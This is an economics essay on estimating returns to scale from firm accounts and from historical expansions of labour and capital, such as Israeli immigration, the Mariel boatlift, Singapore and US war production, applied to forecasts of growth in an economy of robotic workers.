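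An assumption that is fair on average can give the wrong sign when applied to each industry separately. In *Returns to Scale, Productivity Measurement, and Trends in U.S. Manufacturing Misallocation*, Ho and Ruzic estimate how much output American manufacturing lost between 1982 and 2007 because workers and machines were in the wrong factories. If every factory has constant returns and charges the same markup, this loss grew by 29%. When they let markups and returns differ between industries, it shrank by 13%.

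### Revenue in place of output

Most firm records contain sales in dollars or euros, not the number of shoes or haircuts. Dividing sales by an industry price index removes general inflation, but not the difference between one firm's prices and its rivals'. A firm that doubles its output usually has to cut its price to sell it all. If a 1% price cut raises the number of units sold by 5%, doubling output means cutting the price by about 13%, so revenue rises by a factor of 1.74. A firm with constant returns then appears to have a γ of 0.8.

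In *Using Firm Optimization to Evaluate and Estimate Returns to Scale*, Gorodnichenko argues that firm-level studies have for this reason been estimating how revenue, not output, responds to inputs. For a firm that sets its price to maximise profit, the response of revenue is γ divided by the markup, which equals 1 minus the profit share of revenue by the identity between scale, markups and profits. An estimate of 0.8 therefore implies that a fifth of revenue is pure profit. Gorodnichenko finds that many published estimates imply implausibly large profits.

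An estimate of 0.98 has the opposite weakness, because it is believable but provides little information about production. It fits both a firm with a γ of 1 and a markup of 2% and a firm with a γ of 1.1 and a markup of 12%, since both keep about 2% of revenue as profit. The main European average could be close to 1 largely because most firms make modest profits. That would explain why the estimate rises from 0.98 to 1.08 when McAdam and colleagues allow for market power. Their correction relies on the strong assumption that all firms in an industry face equally price-sensitive customers.

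McAdam and colleagues cannot separate out fixed costs in their data. Because of these costs, a firm's average cost may fall as it grows even if its production has constant returns.

### Idle capacity and the cost of expanding

Industry studies get most of their information from booms and recessions, so they share a problem with Hall's test: official data miss changes in how hard firms work their machines and people. Basu and Fernald prefer to correct for this using the length of the working week. A firm that wants more output will use every available method until an extra unit of output costs the same by each, so when it pays for more overtime, it is probably also running extra shifts and asking for more effort.

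The correction can be large compared with the precision needed in γ. Basu, Fernald and Shapiro (2000), in *Productivity Growth in the 1990s*, estimate that fuller use of people and machines added about half a percentage point a year to measured American productivity growth between 1992 and 1994. If recorded inputs grew by 3% a year and true returns were constant, failing to correct for that half-point would give an estimated γ of 1.17 instead of 1.

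Expansion biases estimates in the opposite direction, making returns look too low. While a firm installs machines and trains recruits, some of its people are not producing anything, so output temporarily lags behind inputs. A regression on short-run data can therefore wrongly suggest permanently decreasing returns. In the equations of Basu and colleagues, this lost output slows growth only when investment is rising relative to the capital stock. An economy that invests a large but steady fraction of its capital stock produces less than it otherwise would, but grows at the same rate. Expansion would therefore slow the start of a robotic build-out more than its later doublings.

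Data from firm accounts have their own measurement errors. McAdam and colleagues count employees rather than hours, and measure capital by its book value, which depends partly on when a firm bought its buildings and machines. Such errors usually lower estimates, while idle capacity tends to raise them. There is no reason to expect these biases to cancel, and nobody knows which is larger in a given set of data.

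### What one firm's returns say about an economy

Doubling a firm's measured inputs means doubling its land too, because the book value of its capital normally includes any land it owns, and its purchased services include rented premises. A country can't double its land, so even if every firm has a γ of 1, the economy's γ for labour and capital is below 1 by about land's share of income.

The effect of scarce minerals is even harder to see in these data. If copper miners have to dig poorer ore, a cable-maker pays more for copper, but a tonne of copper still makes as much cable as before, so the cable-maker's γ stays at 1 and only mining shows lower returns. McAdam and colleagues leave out mining, farming, electricity supply and property, the industries where scarce resources would lower returns most. Basu and Fernald include mining and farming, and their average for the private economy is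 below their average for manufacturing, though measurement problems could explain that as easily as scarcity could.

Decreasing returns inside firms need not hold back an economy. If a catering company becomes less efficient above 50 employees, the economy can still double its catering by doubling the number of companies. The 32% of European industries with decreasing returns are therefore weaker evidence against compounding growth than they seem, unless their firms depend on something that can't be copied, such as a site beside a famous square. Increasing returns inside firms can carry over to the economy more easily, because firms that gain from growing tend to grow.

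Connections between firms can also raise the economy's γ above that of individual firms. Caballero and Lyons (1989), in *The Role of External Economies in U.S. Manufacturing*, developed a way to jointly estimate a producer's own returns and the benefits it gets from others, though Basu and Fernald's objection to value added applies here too. LaFortune, Lewis and colleagues, in *Changing Returns to Scale in Manufacturing, 1880-1930*, separated the two effects by comparing the same industries in different American cities. Manufacturing had decreasing returns on average once the benefits of being near other producers were excluded, while earlier studies that combined the effects had mostly found otherwise. Returns rose substantially after 1910. A new factory town for robots might quickly gain some of the benefits of having producers close together, since its designers could choose where everything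 goes.

Market growth can also cause Basu and Fernald's shift between producers. In *The Darwinian Returns to Scale*, David Baqaee, Emmanuel Farhi and Kunal Sangani use data on Belgian manufacturers to model the effects of market growth. Competition intensifies, and sales move towards firms with high markups, which had been producing less than was best for society. Most of the gain comes from this reallocation, which turns mildly increasing returns within firms into much larger ones for the economy. This probably couldn't continue through ten doublings, because resources can move to the high-markup firms only until those firms have most of them.

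Lashkaripour and Lugovskyy (2018), in *Industry-Level Scale Economies*, use firms' trade records to estimate the gains from scale. They find that these gains are smaller than standard theories assume and vary considerably between industries. Standard trade models tie the gains to how poorly products substitute for one another, so this finding counts against the higher values of γ that such models can produce.

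### The precision a long extrapolation needs

When the stock of workers and machines is multiplied by N, the growth rate before depreciation is multiplied by N^(γ−1). The next table applies this formula to the European averages, after converting them to value added. The calculation assumes that materials make up half of costs, close to the average of 0.51 that Kariel and Savagar report for Britain, and it leaves out land.

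| γ for firms | Source of the figure | γ for the economy | Growth rate after a 1,000-fold expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | Firms have no power over prices | 0.96 | 0.76 times as high |
| 1.03 | The same, weighted by output | 1.06 | 1.5 times as high |
| 1.08 | Firms have power over prices | 1.17 | 3.3 times as high |

All three figures come from the same firms' accounts. The final growth rate differs more than fourfold between the top and bottom rows, so growth that starts at 30% a year would end at 23% or 100%. If land had a constant 5% share, counting it would lower every value in the third column by about 0.05 and every final growth rate by about 30%.

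Predicting the growth rate after a 1,000-fold expansion to within 10% would require knowing the economy's γ to within about 0.014, and the γ of its firms to within about 0.007. The smallest standard error in Basu and Fernald's table of industry averages is 0.02. Their corrected value-added estimate for the private economy is 1.03 with a standard error of 0.18, which gives a 95% range from 0.68 to 1.38. Across that range, growth after the expansion would be anywhere from about a tenth of its initial rate to 14 times that rate. Data on more firms would shrink the standard errors but would not settle whether markups are 2% or 12%.

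The same evidence is good enough for a short extrapolation. After two doublings, an economy that started at 30% a year would be growing at 26% if γ is 0.9 and at 34% if γ is 1.1. Uncertainty about the cost of a robotic worker widens the range of forecasts far more than this.

Firm data also don't show what would happen to firms if the economy around them became many times larger. A tenth of Kariel and Savagar's observations have two employees or fewer, and another tenth have 367 or more, so the data do show how well firms can run at sizes that differ by a factor of about 180. But all these firms operate within economies close to their present size, with the land, ore and customers that those economies have.

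## What happened when whole economies added workers or capital

A few historical episodes come closer than firm records to showing what happens when a whole economy grows. Some countries took in large numbers of workers at once, others built up machinery very quickly, and the United States expanded its war industries many times over in the early 1940s. An economy of robotic workers would multiply workers and machines together, several times over, within a decade or two, which none of these economies did.

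### How capital catches up with new workers

Under constant returns, a sudden influx of workers should lower output per worker and wages only until investment catches up. Suppose an economy has 100 workers, 100 machines and an output of 100, with exponents of 0.7 on labour and 0.3 on capital. If 15 more workers arrive, output rises to 110.3, so output per worker falls by about 4% and wages fall with it. Each machine has more people to run it and earns 10% more. Investors therefore build more machines until the return on each machine falls back to its old level, which happens at 115 machines. Output is then 115, and output per worker is back where it started.

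If γ were below 1, output per worker would not recover fully, and if γ were above 1, it would end up higher than before, but the difference is small for an influx of this size. Once the return to capital is back to normal, output per worker would be about 2% lower than at the start with a γ of 0.9, and about 2% higher with a γ of 1.1.

### Soviet immigrants in Israel

In late 1989 the Soviet Union stopped preventing its Jewish citizens from leaving. Cohen and Hsieh (2000), in *Macroeconomic and Labor Market Impact of Russian Immigration in Israel*, count more than 710,000 who had moved to Israel by 1997. These immigrants raised the working-age population by 15%, with about half of that increase coming in 1990 and 1991. The episode is close to an experiment because Soviet policy, rather than a boom in Israeli wages, set the timing.

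Wages and investment moved in the directions the model predicts. Real wages of native Jewish men fell by 5.3% between 1989 and 1991, after a decade of rapid growth. The return to capital rose until 1992. Annual investment in machinery and equipment rose from 11% of the existing stock in 1989 to 19% in 1994, then eased to about 15%. By 1997 the return to capital was back at its 1989 level. Capital therefore took about seven years to catch up, although people were still arriving.

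The headline result is more dramatic but less secure. Cohen and Hsieh divide wages by an index of technology, and find that these "effective" wages fell by about 20% in two years and had recovered completely by 1997. Most of the fall comes from a 14% rise in the index between 1989 and 1991, and about half of the recovery comes from an 11% drop in it between 1992 and 1997. Israeli technology is unlikely to have got that much worse in five years. The index is a growth-accounting residual, so it includes any change in how hard firms worked their machines and people. It also assumes constant returns, so the recovery of effective wages can't be independent evidence for them.

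When Cohen and Hsieh simulate immigration alone, wages fall by almost 8% and in 1998 are still 1% below their old level. The simulation matches the 20% fall only after they add the swings in measured technology.

Eckstein and Weiss (2001), in *The Integration of Immigrants from the Former Soviet Union*, dispute that native wages fell much. New immigrants earned about half as much as comparable natives, partly because engineers and doctors first took unskilled jobs, so Eckstein and Weiss count each immigrant in proportion to their wage. On that measure, the workforce grew more slowly at first, and capital per unit of labour stayed roughly constant throughout. Under constant returns, native wages should also have stayed roughly constant, and Eckstein and Weiss report that they did.

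Capital per worker fell and then recovered in one account and barely moved in the other, yet constant returns are consistent with both. The episode is therefore weak evidence about γ, because a 2% difference in output per worker is too small to detect among much larger swings in technology and labour quality.

Studies that compare groups of Israeli workers disagree as well. According to *The Impact Of Mass Migration On The Israeli Labor Market* (2001), native wages grew more slowly in occupations that took in more immigrants. The effect disappears when the study uses immigrants' former Soviet occupations to predict which occupations they would enter in Israel. Cohen and Hsieh object that those former occupations hardly predict the jobs immigrants got. Hercowitz and Yashiv (2002), in *A Macroeconomic Experiment in Mass Immigration*, look at the whole economy and find that native employment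 fell about a year after immigrants arrived. They attribute the delay to immigrants buying goods, and so creating work for others, before they found jobs themselves.

Some economists expected increasing returns to leave Israelis better off. Brezis and Krugman, in *Immigration, Investment, and Real Wages*, argued that investment and increasing returns could eventually push real wages above their level before the immigration. Razin (2018), in *Israel's Immigration Story*, says that the immigrants did raise productivity, and links this to Israel's surge in information technology. But the same technology was spreading through other rich countries in the 1990s, so it is hard to tell how much of Israel's gain came from having more people.

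Israel's adjustment was also easier in one respect than it would be for a world economy of robotic workers, because Israel paid for much of its new capital by borrowing abroad, which the world as a whole can't do. Its current-account deficit grew by 8 percentage points of GDP between 1989 and 1996. In other respects Israel's adjustment was harder. It received workers first and had to find machines for them afterwards, whereas an investor in robotic workers could order both together. The immigrants also needed years to learn Hebrew and move into jobs that suited them, a delay that robotic workers wouldn't face.

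The size of the influx matters more than either difference. Israel's increase was 15% over eight years, and five successive increases of that size would make about one doubling.

### The Mariel boatlift

Miami took in a smaller group much faster. In April 1980 Fidel Castro announced that Cubans could leave from the port of Mariel, and about 125,000 had sailed to Florida by September. Card (1989), in *The Impact of the Mariel Boatlift on the Miami Labor Market*, estimates that half of them settled in Miami, where they increased the labour force by 7%. He compared wages and unemployment there with those in Atlanta, Houston, Los Angeles and Tampa, where employment had grown at a similar pace. He found practically no effect on the wages or unemployment of non-Cuban workers, including the less skilled.

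With the exponents used above and no new capital, 7% more workers would lower average wages by only 2%. An effect that small would be hard to find in household surveys, so Card's result is compatible with constant returns even if Miami's capital took years to catch up. Capital may never have needed to catch up, because Miami's population growth slowed from 2.5% a year in the 1970s to 1.4% after the boatlift. By 1986 the area's population was about what forecasters had projected before the boatlift in their low-growth scenario. Card suggests that some Americans who would have moved to Miami went elsewhere.

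*The Wage Impact of the Marielitos* (Borjas 2016) argues that Card looked at the wrong workers. About 60% of the new arrivals had not finished high school, so the number of such workers in Miami rose by 18%. Borjas finds that their wages fell by 10–30% compared with those of similar workers elsewhere, and recovered by 1990. But his sample is tiny, with an average of fewer than 20 Miami men in each annual survey before 1990.

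Peri and Yasenov (2015), in *The Labor Market Effects of a Refugee Wave*, used a larger sample and compared Miami with a combination of cities whose earlier trends best matched its own. They found no significant difference in wages, and attributed Borjas's result to measurement error in small samples. Borjas replied that they had counted teenagers who were still at school as high-school dropouts. Clemens and Hunt (2017), in *The Labor Market Effects of Refugee Waves*, point out that the racial make-up of the small Miami samples changed sharply around 1980 for reasons unrelated to the boatlift, which could produce the apparent fall in wages.

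Clemens and Hunt are more convincing, but the dispute has little bearing on returns to scale. A fall in dropouts' wages would show diminishing returns to one kind of labour when capital and other kinds of labour had hardly increased. Miami's labour force grew by only 7%, about a tenth of a doubling on a log scale, and the studies measure wages and jobs rather than output or the capital stock.

### Expellees in West Germany

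Peters (2019), in *Market Size and Spatial Growth*, studies the largest of these inflows, which followed the Second World War. Between 1945 and 1948, almost 8 million ethnic Germans expelled by governments in eastern Europe increased West Germany's population by about a fifth. The authorities sent many of them to rural districts because housing was available there, so some counties received far more people than others for reasons other than their economic prospects.

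*Market Size and Spatial Growth* reports that counties with more expellees gained manufacturing jobs and had higher income per person for decades. That is more than constant returns predict, and it suggests that a larger local market raised productivity. The measurement is disputed. Ciccone and Nimczik (2024) re-examined the relationship using newly digitised figures for output per worker, and Peters (2024) responded to their criticism by clarifying how he had measured local productivity.

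Even if the gain is real, it comes from comparing counties. A factory that opened in a crowded rural district instead of a city would raise income in the district and lower it in the city. Income per person also rises when people move from farming to better-paid factory work, which can happen under constant returns. A population increase of a fifth is also only about a quarter of a doubling on a logarithmic scale.

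### Large and small countries

Population differences between countries are far larger than any change an influx of people could cause. The United States has nearly 60 times as many people as Denmark, but output per hour is similar in the two countries. If γ were 1.1 and each country relied on its own resources and ideas, American workers would produce about 50% more than Danish workers with the same equipment.

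Statistical comparisons of countries give mixed results. *Does Trade Cause Growth?* (Jeffrey Frankel and David Romer, 1999) estimated that if two countries have the same foreign trade but one has 1% more people and land, its income per person is at least 0.1% higher. That would correspond to a γ of about 1.1, but the estimate is imprecise. *Size Really Doesn't Matter* (Andrew Rose, 2006) compared more than 200 countries and found no consistent link between population and income.

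The two findings can both be right, because small countries trade more. Danish firms can sell to all of Europe and buy machines designed in Germany or Japan. *Trade, Domestic Frictions, and Scale Effects* (Natalia Ramondo, Andrés Rodríguez-Clare and Milagro Saborío-Rodríguez, 2016) shows that standard models with increasing returns overstate the incomes of large countries relative to small ones, even after allowing for trade. The models fit the data better once they include the cost of moving goods and ideas within a large country.

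Comparing countries therefore rules out large gains from a country's own size, but provides much less evidence about gains from the size of the world economy. If the world economy shrank to the size of Denmark's, Danish firms would lose the suppliers and inventions they now get from abroad. The comparison also provides little evidence about the effects of scarce land, because large countries usually have more of it. An economy of robotic workers would have to fit many more factories on the same amount of land.

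### Joining markets together

Opening a border gives firms a larger market without adding any workers or machines. In *The Economic Impact of European Integration* (2008), Andrea Boltho and Barry Eichengreen judged that European incomes would be about 5% lower if the continent had not integrated after the war. In *Institutional Integration and Economic Growth in Europe* (2019), Nauro Campos, Fabrizio Coricelli and Luigi Moretti compared countries that joined the European Union with combinations of similar countries that did not. They estimated an average gain of about 10% after ten years.

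If joining gave a country's firms a market five times as large, a gain of 5% would add 0.03 to γ, and a gain of 10% would add 0.06. The true figures could be higher, because these countries already traded with each other, so the effective increase was probably less than fivefold. They could also be lower, because membership also brings subsidies, foreign investment and new institutions, which may account for part of the gain.

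Daniel Trefler studied Canada's 1989 free-trade agreement with the United States, whose market was about ten times as large. In the Canadian industries that lost the most tariff protection, labour productivity rose by about 15% and employment fell by 12%. Some of the productivity gain came from less productive plants closing, which can only happen once, rather than from any benefit of scale.

These estimates support the view that further specialisation would add only modestly to returns to scale. Over a 1,000-fold expansion, though, an extra 0.03 to 0.06 in returns to scale would make the growth rate 23% to 51% higher. No trade agreement has enlarged a market nearly that much.

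### Bigger cities

People in larger cities produce and earn more. Stuart Rosenthal and William Strange reviewed the evidence in 2004 and concluded that doubling a city's size raises productivity by roughly 3–8%. If this gain is treated as returns to scale, γ is between 1.04 and 1.11.

Some of the higher pay in big cities arises because able people move there, and they would earn more anywhere. In *Learning by Working in Big Cities* (2017), Jorge De la Roca and Diego Puga followed individual Spanish workers to separate this effect from that of the city itself. In a simple comparison, earnings are 3.2% higher in a city twice the size. When they track the same people as they move, the immediate gain is 1.7%. But workers in big cities also gain more valuable experience, and they keep much of the benefit if they leave. Including that experience raises the gain after several years to about 3.6%.

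High rents also drive out businesses that need a lot of space or make little profit, so those that remain look more productive even if being in the city has not made them so. Rents and long commutes offset part of what residents gain. Pierre-Philippe Combes, Gilles Duranton and Laurent Gobillon estimated that when a French urban area grows by 1%, living costs rise by about 0.03% in a town of 100,000 people and by 0.08% in a city the size of Paris. These costs are similar in size to the gains in productivity.

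A national economy may not get even the gains that its cities do. If it doubles by building new cities the same sizes as the old ones, nobody works in a bigger city than before. A growing city can also spread over nearby farmland and bring in food and power from elsewhere, which the whole world cannot do.

Cities provide rare examples of growth on roughly the relevant scale. Shenzhen, in southern China, grew from about 300,000 people in 1980 to 7 million in 2000, more than four doublings in 20 years, and its output grew even faster. But Shenzhen drew workers from the rest of China, and capital and technology from Hong Kong and beyond, so it was a small place growing within a much larger economy. Even with these inflows, its population took over four years on average to double.

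### The Soviet Union's extra machines

Immigration adds workers first and capital later. In the Soviet Union, by contrast, the stock of machines and buildings grew several times faster than the workforce for decades. Output growth fell from nearly 6% a year in the 1950s to about 2% a year in the early 1980s.

In *The Soviet Economic Decline* (1995), William Easterly and Stanley Fischer found that productivity growth had been roughly steady, so a slowdown in technology could not explain the decline in Soviet growth. They argued instead that growth fell because Soviet industry was unusually bad at replacing workers with machines. They estimated the elasticity of substitution at around 0.4, close to Martin Weitzman's 1970 estimate.

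With an elasticity that low, the gains from adding machines shrink quickly. If capital's share of income starts at 40%, quadrupling the machines per worker raises output by 33%, and quadrupling them again adds less than 5%. The production function behind these figures has constant returns to scale, so quadrupling both machines and workers would quadruple output. Soviet planners could order more machines but not more workers to operate them, a limit that robotic workers would remove.

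Other explanations for the slow growth of the later Soviet years would fit constant returns less well. The economic historian Robert Allen argues in *Farm to Factory* (2003) that Soviet planners wasted much of their later investment on rebuilding old factories and on extracting fuel and minerals from Siberia, where costs were far higher. Rising extraction costs would mean decreasing returns to labour and capital together. Growth was probably slow for several reasons, and national totals can't show how much each contributed.

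### East Asia's rapid accumulation

Singapore increased both its workforce and its capital. Alwyn Young calculated in *The Tyranny of Numbers* (1995) that its output grew by 8.7% a year between 1966 and 1990. Investment rose from about a tenth of output in 1960 to over 40% in the 1980s, and the share of the population at work rose from 27% to 51%. After subtracting the contributions of labour and capital, Young found productivity growth of only 0.2% a year, compared with about 2% in Hong Kong, South Korea and Taiwan.

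Many readers took this as a warning that such growth had to end, because a country can put its people to work only once, and after that adding capital brings diminishing returns. Young's method assumes constant returns to scale, so his results can't confirm them, but they do limit how large increasing returns could have been. Singapore's combined inputs grew by about 8.5% a year. If γ had been above 1.02, inputs alone would have produced more growth than Singapore actually had, and its technology would have had to deteriorate for 24 years while it was importing the latest equipment.

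This limit depends on the accuracy of the data. In *What Explains the Industrial Revolution in East Asia?* (2002), Chang-Tai Hsieh pointed out that so much investment in Singapore should have driven down the return to capital, but he found that the return had stayed constant. Using wages and returns to capital instead of quantities of labor and capital, he estimated productivity growth more than 2 percentage points higher than Young had, which would allow a γ of up to about 1.3.

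Singapore's economy grew about sevenfold in those 24 years, or nearly three doublings. Of these economies, it came closest to a many-fold expansion of workers and machines together, but each doubling took over eight years. Singapore was also small enough to buy its steel, fuel and machinery abroad without running short.

### Jones's test of permanent growth effects

In the simple robotic-worker model, a higher rate of investment raises growth permanently. Some economists in the 1980s and 1990s proposed that rich economies already worked this way. They used the equation Y = A·K, in which K includes skills and knowledge as well as machines.

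Suppose an economy has capital worth three years of output and raises investment from 20% to 25% of output. In the Y = A·K model, growth before depreciation rises from 6.7% to 8.3% and stays there. In an ordinary Solow model with a capital exponent of one-third, growth rises temporarily, then returns to its old rate with output about 12% higher than it would have been.

Charles Jones compared these predictions with historical data in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (1995). Investment, especially in machinery, had risen as a share of output in many rich countries since the Second World War, but growth had not risen with it. American income per person had grown at much the same average rate for over a century. His estimates suggested that higher investment raises growth for no more than about a decade.

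Ellen McGrattan replied in *A Defense of AK Growth Models* (1998) that investment and growth do move together in data covering longer periods and more countries. Her evidence shows a correlation, though, and countries may invest more because they expect to grow. Jones's result remains a serious problem for the view that today's economies already compound through investment alone.

Jones found that higher investment raised growth only temporarily, which is consistent with constant returns to labour and capital. In all the countries he studied, investment could buy machines but not workers, and the Solow model also predicts a temporary effect in that case. Robotic workers are supposed to make the effect permanent, but his test can't show whether they would. The investment rates he studied also changed by just a few percentage points over decades.

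### American war production

The Second World War provides better evidence about speed. The table gives official American figures for the years before and during the war.

| Product | Before | Wartime peak | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant ships (deadweight tons) | 1.1 million in 1941 | 19 million in 1943 | 17-fold |
| Military aircraft | 6,000 in 1940 | 96,000 in 1944 | 16-fold |
| Aluminium (short tons) | 206,000 in 1940 | 920,000 in 1943 | 4.5-fold |
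| Steel (short tons) | 67 million in 1940 | 90 million in 1944 | 1.3-fold |

During the Second World War, US aircraft production doubled every year for four years, the pace that some forecasters expect from an automated economy. Steel production rose by only a third. Aircraft makers started small and could draw on the rest of the economy, as makers of humanoid robots can today, while steelmakers already supplied the whole country. Real GDP grew by about 75% between 1940 and 1944, a rate that doubles output in roughly five years. Robert Higgs has argued that even this figure is too high, because the government set the prices of the weapons that made up so much of output.

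Much of that growth came from putting idle people and factories to work. Unemployment fell from 14.6% in 1940 to 1.2% in 1944. The number of people in civilian jobs or the armed forces rose from 48 million to 65 million, and the average working week in manufacturing went from 38 to 45 hours. Car makers stopped building civilian cars in early 1942 and switched to tanks, engines and aircraft. An economy could not repeat any of these steps to double again, although robotic workers might supply new labour each time.

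Shortages appeared within two years. Machine tools ran short first, followed by steel, copper and aluminium, which the government rationed among war industries from late 1942. Japan's conquests in south-east Asia cut off most of the natural rubber supply, so the United States had to build a synthetic rubber industry, which raised its output from a few thousand tons in 1941 to more than 700,000 in 1944. Workers were also scarce by 1943.

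New factories also competed with existing ones for materials. In 1942 the economists Simon Kuznets and Robert Nathan calculated that the military's plans for the following year exceeded what the economy could make, and officials cut the plans. Officials also halted work on many unfinished plants, because building them took steel and copper that existing plants needed. This trade-off between making machines and making materials determines the von Neumann growth rate. Large plants also took time. Ford broke ground on its Willow Run bomber factory in 1941 but did not reach its target of one aircraft an hour until 1944.

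Costs fell quickly in some industries, which may look like increasing returns. The first Liberty ship, a standard cargo vessel, took about eight months to build, but by 1943 the average was around six weeks. Peter Thompson found in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (2001) that earlier studies had exaggerated the role of experience, because shipyards had also installed much more equipment. Alexander Field goes further, arguing in *The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization for the Second World War* (2022) that productivity in manufacturing as a whole fell during the war, as firms struggled with shortages and unfamiliar products.
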